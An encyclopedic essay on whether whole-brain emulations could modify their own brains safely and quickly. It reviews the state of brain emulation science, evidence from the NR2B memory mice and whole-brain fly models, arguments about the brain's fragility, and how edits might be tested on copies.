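# Speed and safety of self-modification by whole-brain emulations

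## What an emulation is and why it might be able to change itself

Whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Its makers would scan the person's brain in very fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model so that it thinks and behaves as the person would. The model is called an emulation, an "upload" or an "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and as of October 2026 nobody has fully emulated an animal's either. Several people who write about the prospect have concluded that an emulation could change its own brain more safely and quickly than a living person can, because it could try each change on a copy, keep the changes that worked, and return to a stored version of itself after the ones that did not. An edit here means any deliberate change to the simulated neurons, their connections, their chemistry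 or the software that runs them.

### From a brain to a running model

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a technical plan that grew from a 2007 workshop in Oxford. First, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and image every piece. The workshop's rough consensus was that the scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces each neuron from image to image, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another), classifies the cells, and estimates the numbers that describe how each cell behaves. Finally, a program uses these numbers to compute, moment by moment, how every neuron changes under the influence of the others.

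A brain also needs something to sense and something to move, so the plan includes a simulated body and simulated surroundings. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on the social effects of the technology, Hanson (1994) expected that an upload with no connection to the world would go crazy or attempt suicide.

Images of dead tissue show which neurons connect, but not how fast a given neuron recovers after firing or exactly how strong a given synapse is. Modellers have to fit those values to recordings from living brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats recording brain activity as a core capability, alongside wiring maps and computer modelling.

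The plan requires little understanding of how the brain as a whole works. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, would be enough to produce thought and personality, even if no one could explain them. Hanson compared the job to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. If they are right, the first emulations could be built before anyone has a good theory of why their brains work. An editor could then have access to every part of an emulation without knowing what most of the parts were for. That is much of the appeal of trying edits on copies, but it also makes it unclear how often an edit would help.

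### Emulating a brain and imitating one

A program can behave like a brain without working like one. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how researchers at its Virginia campus trained an artificial neural network on recordings of flies walking and flying until it could make a virtual fly move much as a real one does. Nothing inside the network has to correspond to any particular neuron in a fly.

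Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. Suppose a brain in state x(t) at time t receives inputs I and moves to its next state by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its outward behaviour is a function of its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation therefore matches the brain's internal dynamics, and its behaviour matches as a result.

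No model could meet a strict version of this standard for long. Even three connected neurons can produce chaos, in which tiny initial differences between two systems grow until the systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation would then behave in a way that the original brain might equally well have behaved.

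The difference between the two kinds of model matters for self-modification because what neuroscientists know about a synapse or a transmitter could guide an edit to an emulation, which has a counterpart of that synapse, but not an edit to an imitation.

Researchers don't yet know how much detail the model must reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from high-level modules of information processing down to quantum interactions within molecules. In an informal poll, most of the 2007 workshop's participants placed the requirement between the fourth level, networks of neurons that fire in pulses, and the sixth, which adds the electrical state of each cell's membrane and the concentrations of its chemicals. These estimates assume that below some level, finer detail doesn't affect the brain's larger behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if no such level exists, whole-brain emulation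 is infeasible.

### Four properties, and where each comes from

The case for safe and fast self-modification rests on exact copying, saved states, access to every simulated part, and adjustable speed. These properties have different sources, though people sometimes assume that any software mind would automatically have all four.

Exact copying takes the least extra work. A digital emulation's state at any instant is a finite collection of numbers, which a computer can copy without error. The two minds would be identical at the moment of copying, then diverge as their experiences differed. (Whether the second would be conscious, or the same person, is a separate dispute.) A saved state is a stored copy of all these numbers, from which the emulation can start again.

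Even so, both depend on the hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that an emulation might run partly on specialised hardware, and Hanson wrote that back-ups would be possible only if builders added extra wiring to read brain states out and write them in. An emulation on chips without such wiring could be as hard to copy as a living brain. Copying also takes time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would occupy one to three petabytes of memory, a petabyte being a million gigabytes. At 100 gigabytes a second, copying one petabyte takes a little under three hours, which is practical for an occasional back-up but less so for thousands of trials. Builders who want to repeat an experiment exactly must also record the surroundings and the source of any random noise in the model. Otherwise two runs from the same saved state will diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

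Because an emulation is software, any variable it stores can be read or changed, but it stores only what its model includes. A model built at the fourth of the eleven levels, for example, stores no transmitter concentrations, so no edit could raise one the way a drug does. A coarser model takes less computing power to run but offers fewer things to edit. Access also depends on permission, since the company or government that owns the computer might be able to edit the emulation when the emulation itself could not.

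Speed depends most heavily on engineering. An emulation's speed-up is the time it experiences, called subjective time, divided by calendar time. At a speed-up of 1,000, a subjective year takes about nine hours. Any program can be paused or slowed, but running an emulation faster than a living brain requires fast enough hardware, and the evidence so far suggests that current hardware falls short. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), describes a run in which researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The processors spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another, so faster arithmetic alone would not have solved the problem. The model was also crude, with several times fewer synapses per neuron than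 a real brain and wiring that the team extrapolated from an MRI scan.

A faster emulation also needs surroundings that respond at its speed. Hanson calculated that a physical body able to keep up with a mind running about 260 times faster than usual would be roughly seven millimetres tall. A virtual body avoids that limit but requires more computing.

### Where the science stands

Zanichelli and colleagues set a fairly demanding minimum for a brain emulation, which must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish cell types, and operate on the timescale of single nerve impulses. They count a brain as whole if the emulation covers 95 per cent of its neurons across 95 per cent of its volume. The table draws on their survey and on Schons's essay.

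| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete | nervous system, body and surroundings together reproduce basic behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | incomplete in 2025 | basic models covering all neurons |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for both sexes | whole-brain model predicts neural responses in feeding and grooming |
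| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | parts of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent of the brain | simplified runs at full scale |

Brain mapping is further along than the recording of brain activity. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. But no one has yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons in any animal. Researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 per cent of the larval zebrafish's brain, for minutes or hours at a time and usually too slowly to catch individual impulses. A short summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier,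 ahead of hardware and algorithms.

The field became briefly famous in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering picture of a fly's brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains how the system worked. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activated the matching sensory neurons in an existing model of the fly's brain, which then ran for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software read a small, hand-picked set of the neurons that carry signals from brain to body and translated their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "turn left". Ready-made controllers in the virtual body carried out the commands, and the cycle began again.

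Critics objected that most of the behaviour came from the body's programming rather than the brain model. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into leg movements, and Eon's system included none of them. According to the essay, a few lines of code (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* added that a body programmed to balance and walk can make even random signals look like behaviour, and that validation has to compare the model's internal activity with a real fly's.

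In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until it walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, as conceding that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". Andregg defended the work by saying that uploading comes in degrees. That may be true, but then the published brain model that Eon borrowed was already a partial upload, and the announcement added little to it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) was much more careful than the headline, and called the fly a work in progress. The new male map prompted more fly demonstrations in September. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of those whose code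 he could trace lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

In that episode, a fly with a worm's brain would have passed a test that measured only walking, once training had fitted the brain to the legs. Anyone who plans to judge edited copies of an emulation by their behaviour faces the same problem with a far more complicated animal.

Schons expects a well-validated model of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times higher and that a human emulation could take a further 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away. The two estimates are not independent,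 since Schons led the 2025 survey and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote it. Shiu, who holds shares in Eon, was also a co-author. Eon is more hopeful. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That looks very unlikely, given how little of the mouse brain anyone has mapped or recorded.

Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their makers would have to pool data from many brains. An emulation as the term is used here, a model with one particular person's memories and character, would come later still.

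### The argument

The idea of altering an emulated mind by trial and error dates back at least to 1994, when Hanson noted that crude interventions, such as the equivalent of psychoactive drugs, could be combined with the ability to rerun an experiment from an identical starting point. He raised this as a way investors might reshape the values of uploads, but did not recommend it. He also expected uploads to stay mentally much like ordinary people while the brain remained poorly understood. Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the subject in 2009, and Carl Shulman in 2010 and Kaj Sotala in 2012 described testing changes on copies. In 2011, Koene argued in *Embracing competitive developments* that full access to the operations underlying a mind would permit "gradual and tentative modifications", even to what the mind finds rewarding. Koene also warned in the abstract that human intelligence may be so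 finely balanced that most modifications would endanger survival.

These writers have a copy-and-test procedure in mind. Someone starts a test copy from a saved state, edits it, tests it, compares it with an unedited copy, and then adopts or discards the edit. One complete pass is called a round. The argument depends on six premises.

1. Whoever runs an emulation can copy it and save its state exactly.
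2. Some feasible edits would improve it.
3. Tests can tell these edits from the rest.
4. A failed edit costs only a copy.
5. That cost is acceptable.
6. Rounds can be quick, and there can be many of them.

Therefore emulations could change themselves more safely and faster than biological people can.

Self-modification could be fast without being safe. If the third premise is false, a saved state gives little protection because nobody would know when to restore it, and quick rounds of changes would accumulate undetected faults.

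## Which changes are possible, and how often one would help

The argument requires that some feasible edits improve an emulation, even if such edits are rare. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expected most experimental changes to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. He still thought the experiments could be worthwhile, because a few changes might make it more productive and the experimenters could delete the failures. Nobody has measured what share of edits would help. The evidence comes from altered mice, reasoning about evolution, and simulations of a fly's brain.

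### Kinds of edit

Edits differ in how much the editor has to know beforehand. Blind variation needs the least. An editor might nudge the strength of every synapse in the frontal cortex up or down at random by a few per cent, do this differently in each of a thousand test copies, and look for a copy that did better at some task. All this takes is a way of scoring the copies. (An evolutionary search, which breeds from the best copies round after round, starts like this.)

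A change to a global setting applies one rule to the whole brain, such as doubling the emulation's speed or adding 10% more neurons to every region. The editor needn't know what any region does, but has to assume that the parts will still work together when they all change at once.

Imitation copies an effect that doctors or geneticists have already seen in a living brain. For example, the attention drug methylphenidate (Ritalin) slows the removal of dopamine from synapses, so an editor could slow the same process in the simulation. Shulman proposed copying the effects of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes in this way. Imitation is probably the best place to begin, because an editor who knows what the drug does at the synapse, and has a model detailed enough to include it, doesn't need to know why the change helps people concentrate.

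Altering specific circuits takes more knowledge. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) repeats Shulman's suggestion that someone might edit an upload's brain state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. The editor would have to find the neurons responsible for those effects and learn what else they do.

Adding a new module is the most demanding change. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a region that would perceive computer programs much as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as the visual cortex recognises a blue object as blue under yellow or red light, a codic cortex would recognise two programs as the same piece of code if they computed the same sequence of numbers by different methods. Its designer would have to work out which features of the code to extract and how to feed the result to a brain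 that has never had such an input.

### A mouse with a better memory

In 1999 Tang and colleagues reported that they had improved the memory of healthy mice by changing one component of the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving side of many synapses. The receptor opens fully only when the sending cell releases its transmitter while the receiving cell is already active, and its opening sets off the changes that strengthen the synapse. Young animals have more of a subunit called NR2B in these receptors than adults do. Tsien, the study's senior author, told Leff (1999) that extra NR2B should hold the channel open for longer, as in a juvenile, and leave the adult brain more flexible. The team inserted extra copies of the NR2B gene, which raised NR2B in the forebrain.

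*Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* (Flinn, 2016) describes the tests. In one, mice explored two identical objects and later met one of them again beside a new one. A mouse that remembers the old object spends longer sniffing the new one. Normal and altered mice both remembered the old object after a day, but only the altered mice still did after three days. In another test, the experimenters paired a tone with an electric shock. The altered mice froze more than normal mice an hour, a day and ten days later, whether they were back in the same cage or heard the tone in a different one. They also lost the fear faster once the shocks stopped. In a pool with a hidden platform, the two groups performed equally well at first. The altered mice were quicker in the third and fourth sessions, and then the normal mice caught up.

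A second experiment makes these gains look less special. Tang's team put half the normal mice and half the altered mice in a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel for three hours a day over two weeks. Normal mice that had been in the box then did as well as the altered mice on the fear tests, and matched altered mice that had not been in the box on object recognition. *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function* (2001), the team's own account, reports that altered mice did best when they had also been in the box, recognising objects for up to a week, against three days for those that had not. Flinn points out that most laboratory animals live without any such stimulation. The gene may have partly made up for that lack. Anyone who claims that an edit has improved an emulation should have to show that it did more than an equal period of training.

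The edit also had a drawback that the memory tests could not have revealed. In *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) found that altered and normal mice responded alike in tests of acute pain, but the altered mice reacted more strongly after injections that cause inflammation. A later review, *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, reports that the difference appeared only in the last phase of the response to formalin. It also reports that after injections of another irritant, Freund's adjuvant, the altered mice were more sensitive to touch on the first and third days. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports a similar increase in a second line of mice with the same gene, so the effect is unlikely to be due to an accident in making one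 line.

Both effects probably have the same cause. Extra NR2B makes synapses strengthen more readily, and this seems to have affected the synapses that sustain pain as well as those that store memories. The altered mice had extra NR2B in two forebrain areas that process pain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insular cortex, but not in the spinal cord. In normal animals, inflammation raises NR2B in the anterior cingulate, and the same review describes experiments in which drugs that block NR2B reduced the animals' sensitivity.

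To make the same change to an emulation, an editor would have to alter both how long signals last and how synapses learn. In a simple model, each incoming signal adds to a quantity g that acts on the receiving neuron and then fades according to dg/dt = −g/τ, where a larger τ means slower fading. Extra NR2B would mean a larger τ for the part of the signal that passes through NMDA receptors. That alone would change how the neurons fire but would not improve memory. The model also needs a learning rule, which turns joint activity into a lasting change in the strength of a synapse, because with fixed connection strengths there would be no learning to improve. According to the same review, a one-second burst at 100 pulses a second strengthened the mice's synapses more than usual, while 15 minutes at one pulse a second weakened them by the normal amount. The editor would have to reproduce that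 imbalance by increasing the strengthening at high rates and leaving the weakening unchanged.

Software has one clear advantage over the gene, which acted across the forebrain. An editor could change the receptors in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and leave the anterior cingulate as it was. But the reason for sparing the anterior cingulate came from the pain experiments, which followed the memory results, so an editor in 1999 would have had no reason to spare it.

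An emulated adult would also receive the edit all at once, whereas the mice grew up with it and already had stronger NMDA currents than normal mice by 18 days of age. The toy-box experiment is mildly reassuring, because Flinn reports that NR2B in normal adults rose by 250 per cent after two weeks in the box, and their memories improved. But their brains regulated that change themselves and also raised other receptors.

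### Why most edits would probably do harm

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a brain is a poor candidate for upgrades because natural selection has tested its parts only together, each at roughly its usual size and settings. This makes the brain robust within the range tested but does not guarantee that it will work beyond it. A deliberate improvement moves one part outside that range, and every part connected to it then has to work in conditions it never evolved to handle.

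Yudkowsky's main example was further enlarging the frontal cortex, which grew in relative size during human evolution. He pointed to Williams syndrome, in which people lack a stretch of chromosome 7. The rear of their cortex is small while the frontal part is nearly normal, so frontal signals may carry too much weight. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, he thought this imbalance explained why people with the syndrome talk fluently and show little fear of strangers but struggle with shapes and arithmetic. He also noted that an imbalance in the brain's transmitters, possibly quite a small one, can make a healthy person psychotic.

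The Williams syndrome case is weak evidence. Critics replied that the children's verbal skill might come from practice, since language is what they do best, and that linguists who look closely find characteristic errors in their language. The missing stretch of chromosome may also have many effects besides changing the proportions of the cortex. The general argument doesn't depend on this example, and the NR2B mice are a better one, because a change that improved their memory disturbed another system that used the same receptor.

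Even if Yudkowsky is right about most edits, the second premise could still be true. If one edit in a thousand helps, and the trials are independent, an editor who tries a thousand edits has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that helps. Trying three thousand raises the chance to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky acknowledged that trial and error might succeed.

His more damaging claim is that the odds worsen as changes accumulate, because each new edit starts from a brain further from the one that evolved. If, for illustration, one edit in a hundred helps at first and that proportion halves with every edit adopted, the first success would take about 100 trials on average and the tenth about 51,000. A saved state lets the editor undo a failure but doesn't improve those odds. He also warned that some kinds of madness might take a while to appear.

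*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns a similar worry into a test for proposed changes. If a change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the change most likely has a hidden drawback. The NR2B edit looks suspicious on this test. Evolution can clearly produce brains with high NR2B, since young animals have them, but the level falls as they grow up. Greater sensitivity to lasting pain may be the reason, but nobody has shown that it is.

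The test has good answers in some cases, and several are stronger for an emulation than for a living person.

The first is that circumstances have changed since the brain evolved. Bostrom and Sandberg note that the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in a newborn. For most of human history food was scarce, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. Those limits could have kept brains small even if larger ones would have worked better. The birth canal doesn't limit the size of an emulation, and although a larger emulation would need more computing power, its owner could buy that.

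Natural selection also misses improvements. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent, which would need 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. Selection can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though a larger combination of changes would be better. An engineer can plan the whole combination and make it all at once, but an editor who tries small random edits and keeps whatever scores higher is liable to get stuck in the same places as evolution did. This answer therefore applies much more to an editor who understands the brain than to one who relies on trial and error.

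Finally, people want things that never helped their ancestors to have children. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a greater capacity for abstract symbols might be worth having today even if it left less of the cortex for smell, planning movements or navigating by landmarks. That trade would have been bad on the savannah, which explains why it didn't evolve. An emulation that works in a virtual office could presumably give up more of its sense of smell than a person could.

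A good explanation of why evolution gave us a trait removes one reason to be suspicious of changing it, but doesn't tell anyone how to make the change. Bostrom and colleagues make this point about appetite. Modern people would benefit from wanting less food, and it is easy to see why evolution gave them strong cravings, but attempts to reduce those cravings have had limited success despite heavy investment.

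Other critics of Yudkowsky disputed the fragility itself. Bodies are partly modular, which is one reason a surgeon can transplant a kidney, and people sometimes recover abilities after serious brain damage. One critic cited the standard view among systems biologists that living things are robust to disturbance, but conceded that a robust system also resists deliberate change. If that is right, the rest of the brain would compensate for many edits, whether harmful or helpful, so experiments would be less dangerous but would not succeed more often.

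### Running faster and adding neurons

Replying to Yudkowsky in 2009, Hanson named two changes that he expected to avoid the problem. He thought that speeding up every part of the brain by the same factor was almost certain to work. He also considered adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere a good bet, and said an editor could then search for better relative sizes. Biology limited both the speed and the number of neurons, so the fact that evolution did not make these changes is not evidence that they would fail.

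A critic answered that the brain has no single clock that could be sped up. It keeps time through the firing of its neurons, and it learns partly by linking events that occur within a certain interval of each other. A faster brain might therefore learn badly from the outside world.

The objection doesn't apply to an emulation whose surroundings speed up with it. If the computer runs the brain, the body and the virtual room a thousand times faster, every interval keeps its length in subjective time. Problems arise when the emulation deals with something that still runs at the old speed. At a speed-up of 1,000, if a person takes one second to answer a question, the emulation waits nearly 17 subjective minutes. An emulation that learned by trial and error from physical equipment would wait that long to see the result of each action, and its brain might not connect the result to the action. It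 would have to slow down for such work, or use records and deliberate reasoning instead. Speeding up only some brain regions would be far riskier, because signals between them would arrive at the wrong times.

Hanson's case for extra neurons is less convincing. Sotala cites evidence that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among people and across species, and suggests that more parallel capacity might act like a larger working memory. But the correlation among people is only about 0.33 in Bostrom and Sandberg's chapter and 0.4 in the 2021 update, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16 per cent of the variation. The extra neurons in those larger brains also formed connections from the start, as the brains grew.

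An editor would have to decide what each new neuron connects to. One cautious method would be to duplicate every neuron and halve the strength of all outgoing connections, so that each cell receives the same total input as before. The brain should then behave much as it did, but it would be no smarter until noise and learning made the two copies of each neuron diverge, and nobody knows whether that divergence would be useful. Hanson's further step, searching for better relative sizes, gives up the proportional growth that made the first step look safe. Yudkowsky had this kind of change in mind when he brought up Williams syndrome.

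### Switching neurons on and off in a model fly

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence among these sources on how well anyone can predict what an edit will do before trying it. It describes the whole-brain fly model that Eon Systems later borrowed, which contains about 127,400 neurons. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and any neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold fires in turn. The team took the wiring from the fly's brain map and most other values from earlier studies. They tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

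They then switched neurons on or off in the model and made the corresponding change in living flies, mostly by using light to control genetically modified neurons. Much of the work concerned MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. In one experiment they activated 106 types of cell, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 would make MN9 fire, and 10 of those made real flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, four had some effect.

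Experiments confirmed 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the team could check. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because most cells have no effect on the proboscis. In the experiment on 106 cell types, predicting no effect every time would have been right for 87 per cent of them. Without that experiment, accuracy was 84 per cent, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

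Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to weak salt. The model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding, and in living flies it did. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would excite the cell strongly, and experiments confirmed this. Someone who looked only at the direct connections would probably have expected both groups to do so.

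The model also provides a small test of the dispute about fragility. With the correct wiring, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping their overall distribution the same, it did so in only one simulation out of 100. The team also silenced, one at a time, 47 neurons that responded to sugar and could drive MN9. Only 14 of them reduced MN9's firing by a fifth or more when silenced, and silencing generally had less effect when the sugar signal was strong. This simulated circuit tolerated the loss of most single cells but not a full shuffle, so random changes to an emulation would have to stay much closer to the original.

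Shiu and colleagues describe how Sapkal and colleagues used the same model to study another behaviour, walking. Sapkal's team activated neurons involved in walking together with the sugar-sensing neurons that stop it, and correctly identified neurons that regulate walking.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory cell has no effect if the cells it inhibits are already silent. For this reason, the model did not predict that activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, probably by quieting another inhibitory cell. It also made a wrong prediction about a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. The model also omits neuromodulation in general (the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond), direct electrical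 junctions between cells, hunger and other internal states, and differences in the shape of neurons. It also does not learn, because its connection strengths never change.

Those omissions rule out many of the edits that people would most like to make. An imitation of a drug usually acts through neuromodulation, and the NR2B edit acts through learning. Shiu and colleagues showed that a wiring map can predict the immediate effect of switching particular neurons on or off in a few well-studied circuits. They did not try to make the fly better at anything, which would be harder even with a perfect model.

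### Running a brain and improving one

Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that parts and local rules are enough applies only to running a brain. To improve one, an editor needs to know how a change in those rules, acting through billions of neurons, will affect memory, mood or judgement months later. The programmer in Hanson's comparison could move a program without understanding it, but to add a feature, they would have to find the relevant code and see what else depends on it. Sotala similarly argues that a mind in software must understand its own design well enough to know which changes to itself are sensible. An upload may lack that understanding if neuroscience is still incomplete when the upload is made.

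Copy-and-test partly gets around this because an editor can find a useful change without knowing why it works, just as people took useful drugs long before anyone could explain them. But the less the editor understands, the more trials each success is likely to need, and some combinations of changes may be so rare that no practical number of trials would find them.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, and that nobody will be able to reorganise them usefully beyond "a limited set of tweaks". That set could still be large, since he also considers wages once 1,000 useful tweaks are available. His assumption seems right for the first emulations but less secure later on, because an emulation would itself be an excellent instrument for studying the brain. Shiu and colleagues, for example, used a model of the fly brain to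 investigate why one group of touch neurons failed to excite the antennal cleaning cell despite its 78 synapses. When they silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the signal got through. They have yet to confirm the explanation in a living fly, but they now have three particular cells to test. Researchers could run similar experiments on memory or attention circuits in a human emulation, and editing chosen circuits might gradually become as practical as imitating a drug.

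## How an edit would be tested on copies

An editor who can't predict what an edit will do has to test it, so the argument depends heavily on its third premise, that tests can distinguish useful edits from the rest. The proposals for copy-and-test describe it in a few sentences each, without specifying how many copies a test would need or how often its results would be misleading. Ordinary statistics can provide much of this information.

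### One round, step by step

Suppose an emulation wants a better working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind while using them. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) mentions research linking a common variant of the COMT gene to better working memory. The gene's enzyme breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, and people with more dopamine available there tend to remember better. The editor therefore plans to slow the breakdown of simulated dopamine in that region by a fifth.

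A round of testing begins with a saved state of the emulation. Shulman notes that people's productivity varies widely with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and suggests saving an emulation regularly to find the moment when it works best. For a test, states saved at a few ordinary moments would be better than one saved at its best, because an edit that helps a tired mind may not help a rested one.

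The editor then starts several copies from the saved state, editing some (the test copies) and leaving the others alone (the control copies). The editor can first read the dopamine levels in the simulation to check that the edit changed them as intended. Every copy wakes with the same memories, including the memory of agreeing to the experiment, and none knows which kind it is. This keeps expectation from favouring either group, since people who think they have received a treatment often do better. An edited copy may still guess that it was edited because it feels odd, as patients in drug trials sometimes guess from the side effects.

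All the copies spend the same length of time in the same kind of surroundings and take the same tests. If the test copies do better and show no sign of harm, the editor returns to the saved state and repeats the experiment on fresh copies, which have not practised the tests.

If the edit passes again, the emulation can either carry on as the winning test copy, which remembers the tests and keeps whatever else happened to it, or make the same edit in the original. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a version of each for "digital people", which include emulations. A digital person might make hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, then keep the most successful copy and multiply it. Or a copy might meditate for several years, and the original might take up meditation if the copy liked the results. Editing the original is cleaner because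 it brings over only the edit, but if the benefit depended on months of practice afterwards, the original would have to put in those months too.

An unedited mind should decide whether to adopt the edit. Sotala imagines an upload that gets rid of its stress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. It might then not want to undo the change, and a test copy with the same delusion would report that the edit had gone very well.

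The procedure also needs the copies to cooperate. In a footnote to *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky says a copy might do so because it shares the aim of the experiment, expects a pleasant retirement in return, or regards the other copies as itself. He adds that digital people could judge beforehand how likely a copy is to cooperate by examining their own state of mind, since the copy will have the same one. This works for control copies, but a test copy has a slightly different mind from the moment of the edit and may no longer care about the experiment.

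### Three proposals

Shulman describes a process close to selective breeding, in which experimenters would teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. They would delete the rest to free computing power. He suggests treating edits the same way.

Sotala also envisions a large number of copies but puts more weight on testing them. Each copy would undergo intensive tests over a long period, because some modifications could cause long-term problems that nobody notices at first. The editor would then delete the copies whose modifications proved harmful or made no difference.

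In August 2016 Alex Mennen proposed using evolutionary search on uploaded brains to select for something like general intelligence. He expected the average change to be harmful, so the search would produce many psychologically broken copies. He also worried that selecting for intelligence would alter the uploads' values, and suggested long gaps between generations so that the improved minds could find ways to make the next step safer. Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that useful changes will be few, but Mennen reported that when they discussed it, Hanson did not seem very confident that evolutionary search would fail.

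One advantage of emulations for this kind of search is that all the copies descend from the same brain. A neuron in one copy therefore has an exact counterpart in the others, and an editor can take a successful edit from each of two copies and put both into a third. But edits that help separately may clash, and testing eight edits one at a time leaves all 247 of their possible combinations untested.

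Sotala also mentions a less experimental approach, formally proving what a change will do. This could suit some changes to the software that runs the emulation, such as proving that a faster routine for calculating a neuron's voltage always gives the same answer as the old one. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that an edit to the simulated brain itself, such as slowing dopamine breakdown, leaves a person's values unchanged, because the proof would need an exact statement of those values. Edits of this kind would have to be tested by experiment.

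### What the tests would measure

Linssen and Koene list many tests that could check an emulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original person. In an N-back test, people watch a series of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one N places earlier. The Stroop test measures control of attention by showing colour words in the wrong ink, such as "red" printed in green, and asking for the ink's colour. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how readily people change their strategy when the feedback changes. Other tests cover movement, language, planning and social understanding. Linssen and Koene also suggest personal tests of the individual's professional skills and private memories.

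An emulation is meant to match the original's scores, good or bad, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should normally have dyslexia too. But an editor wants to raise one score and leave nearly all the others unchanged. The dopamine edit should improve the emulation's N-back score without changing its French, its sense of humour or its memories of its wedding.

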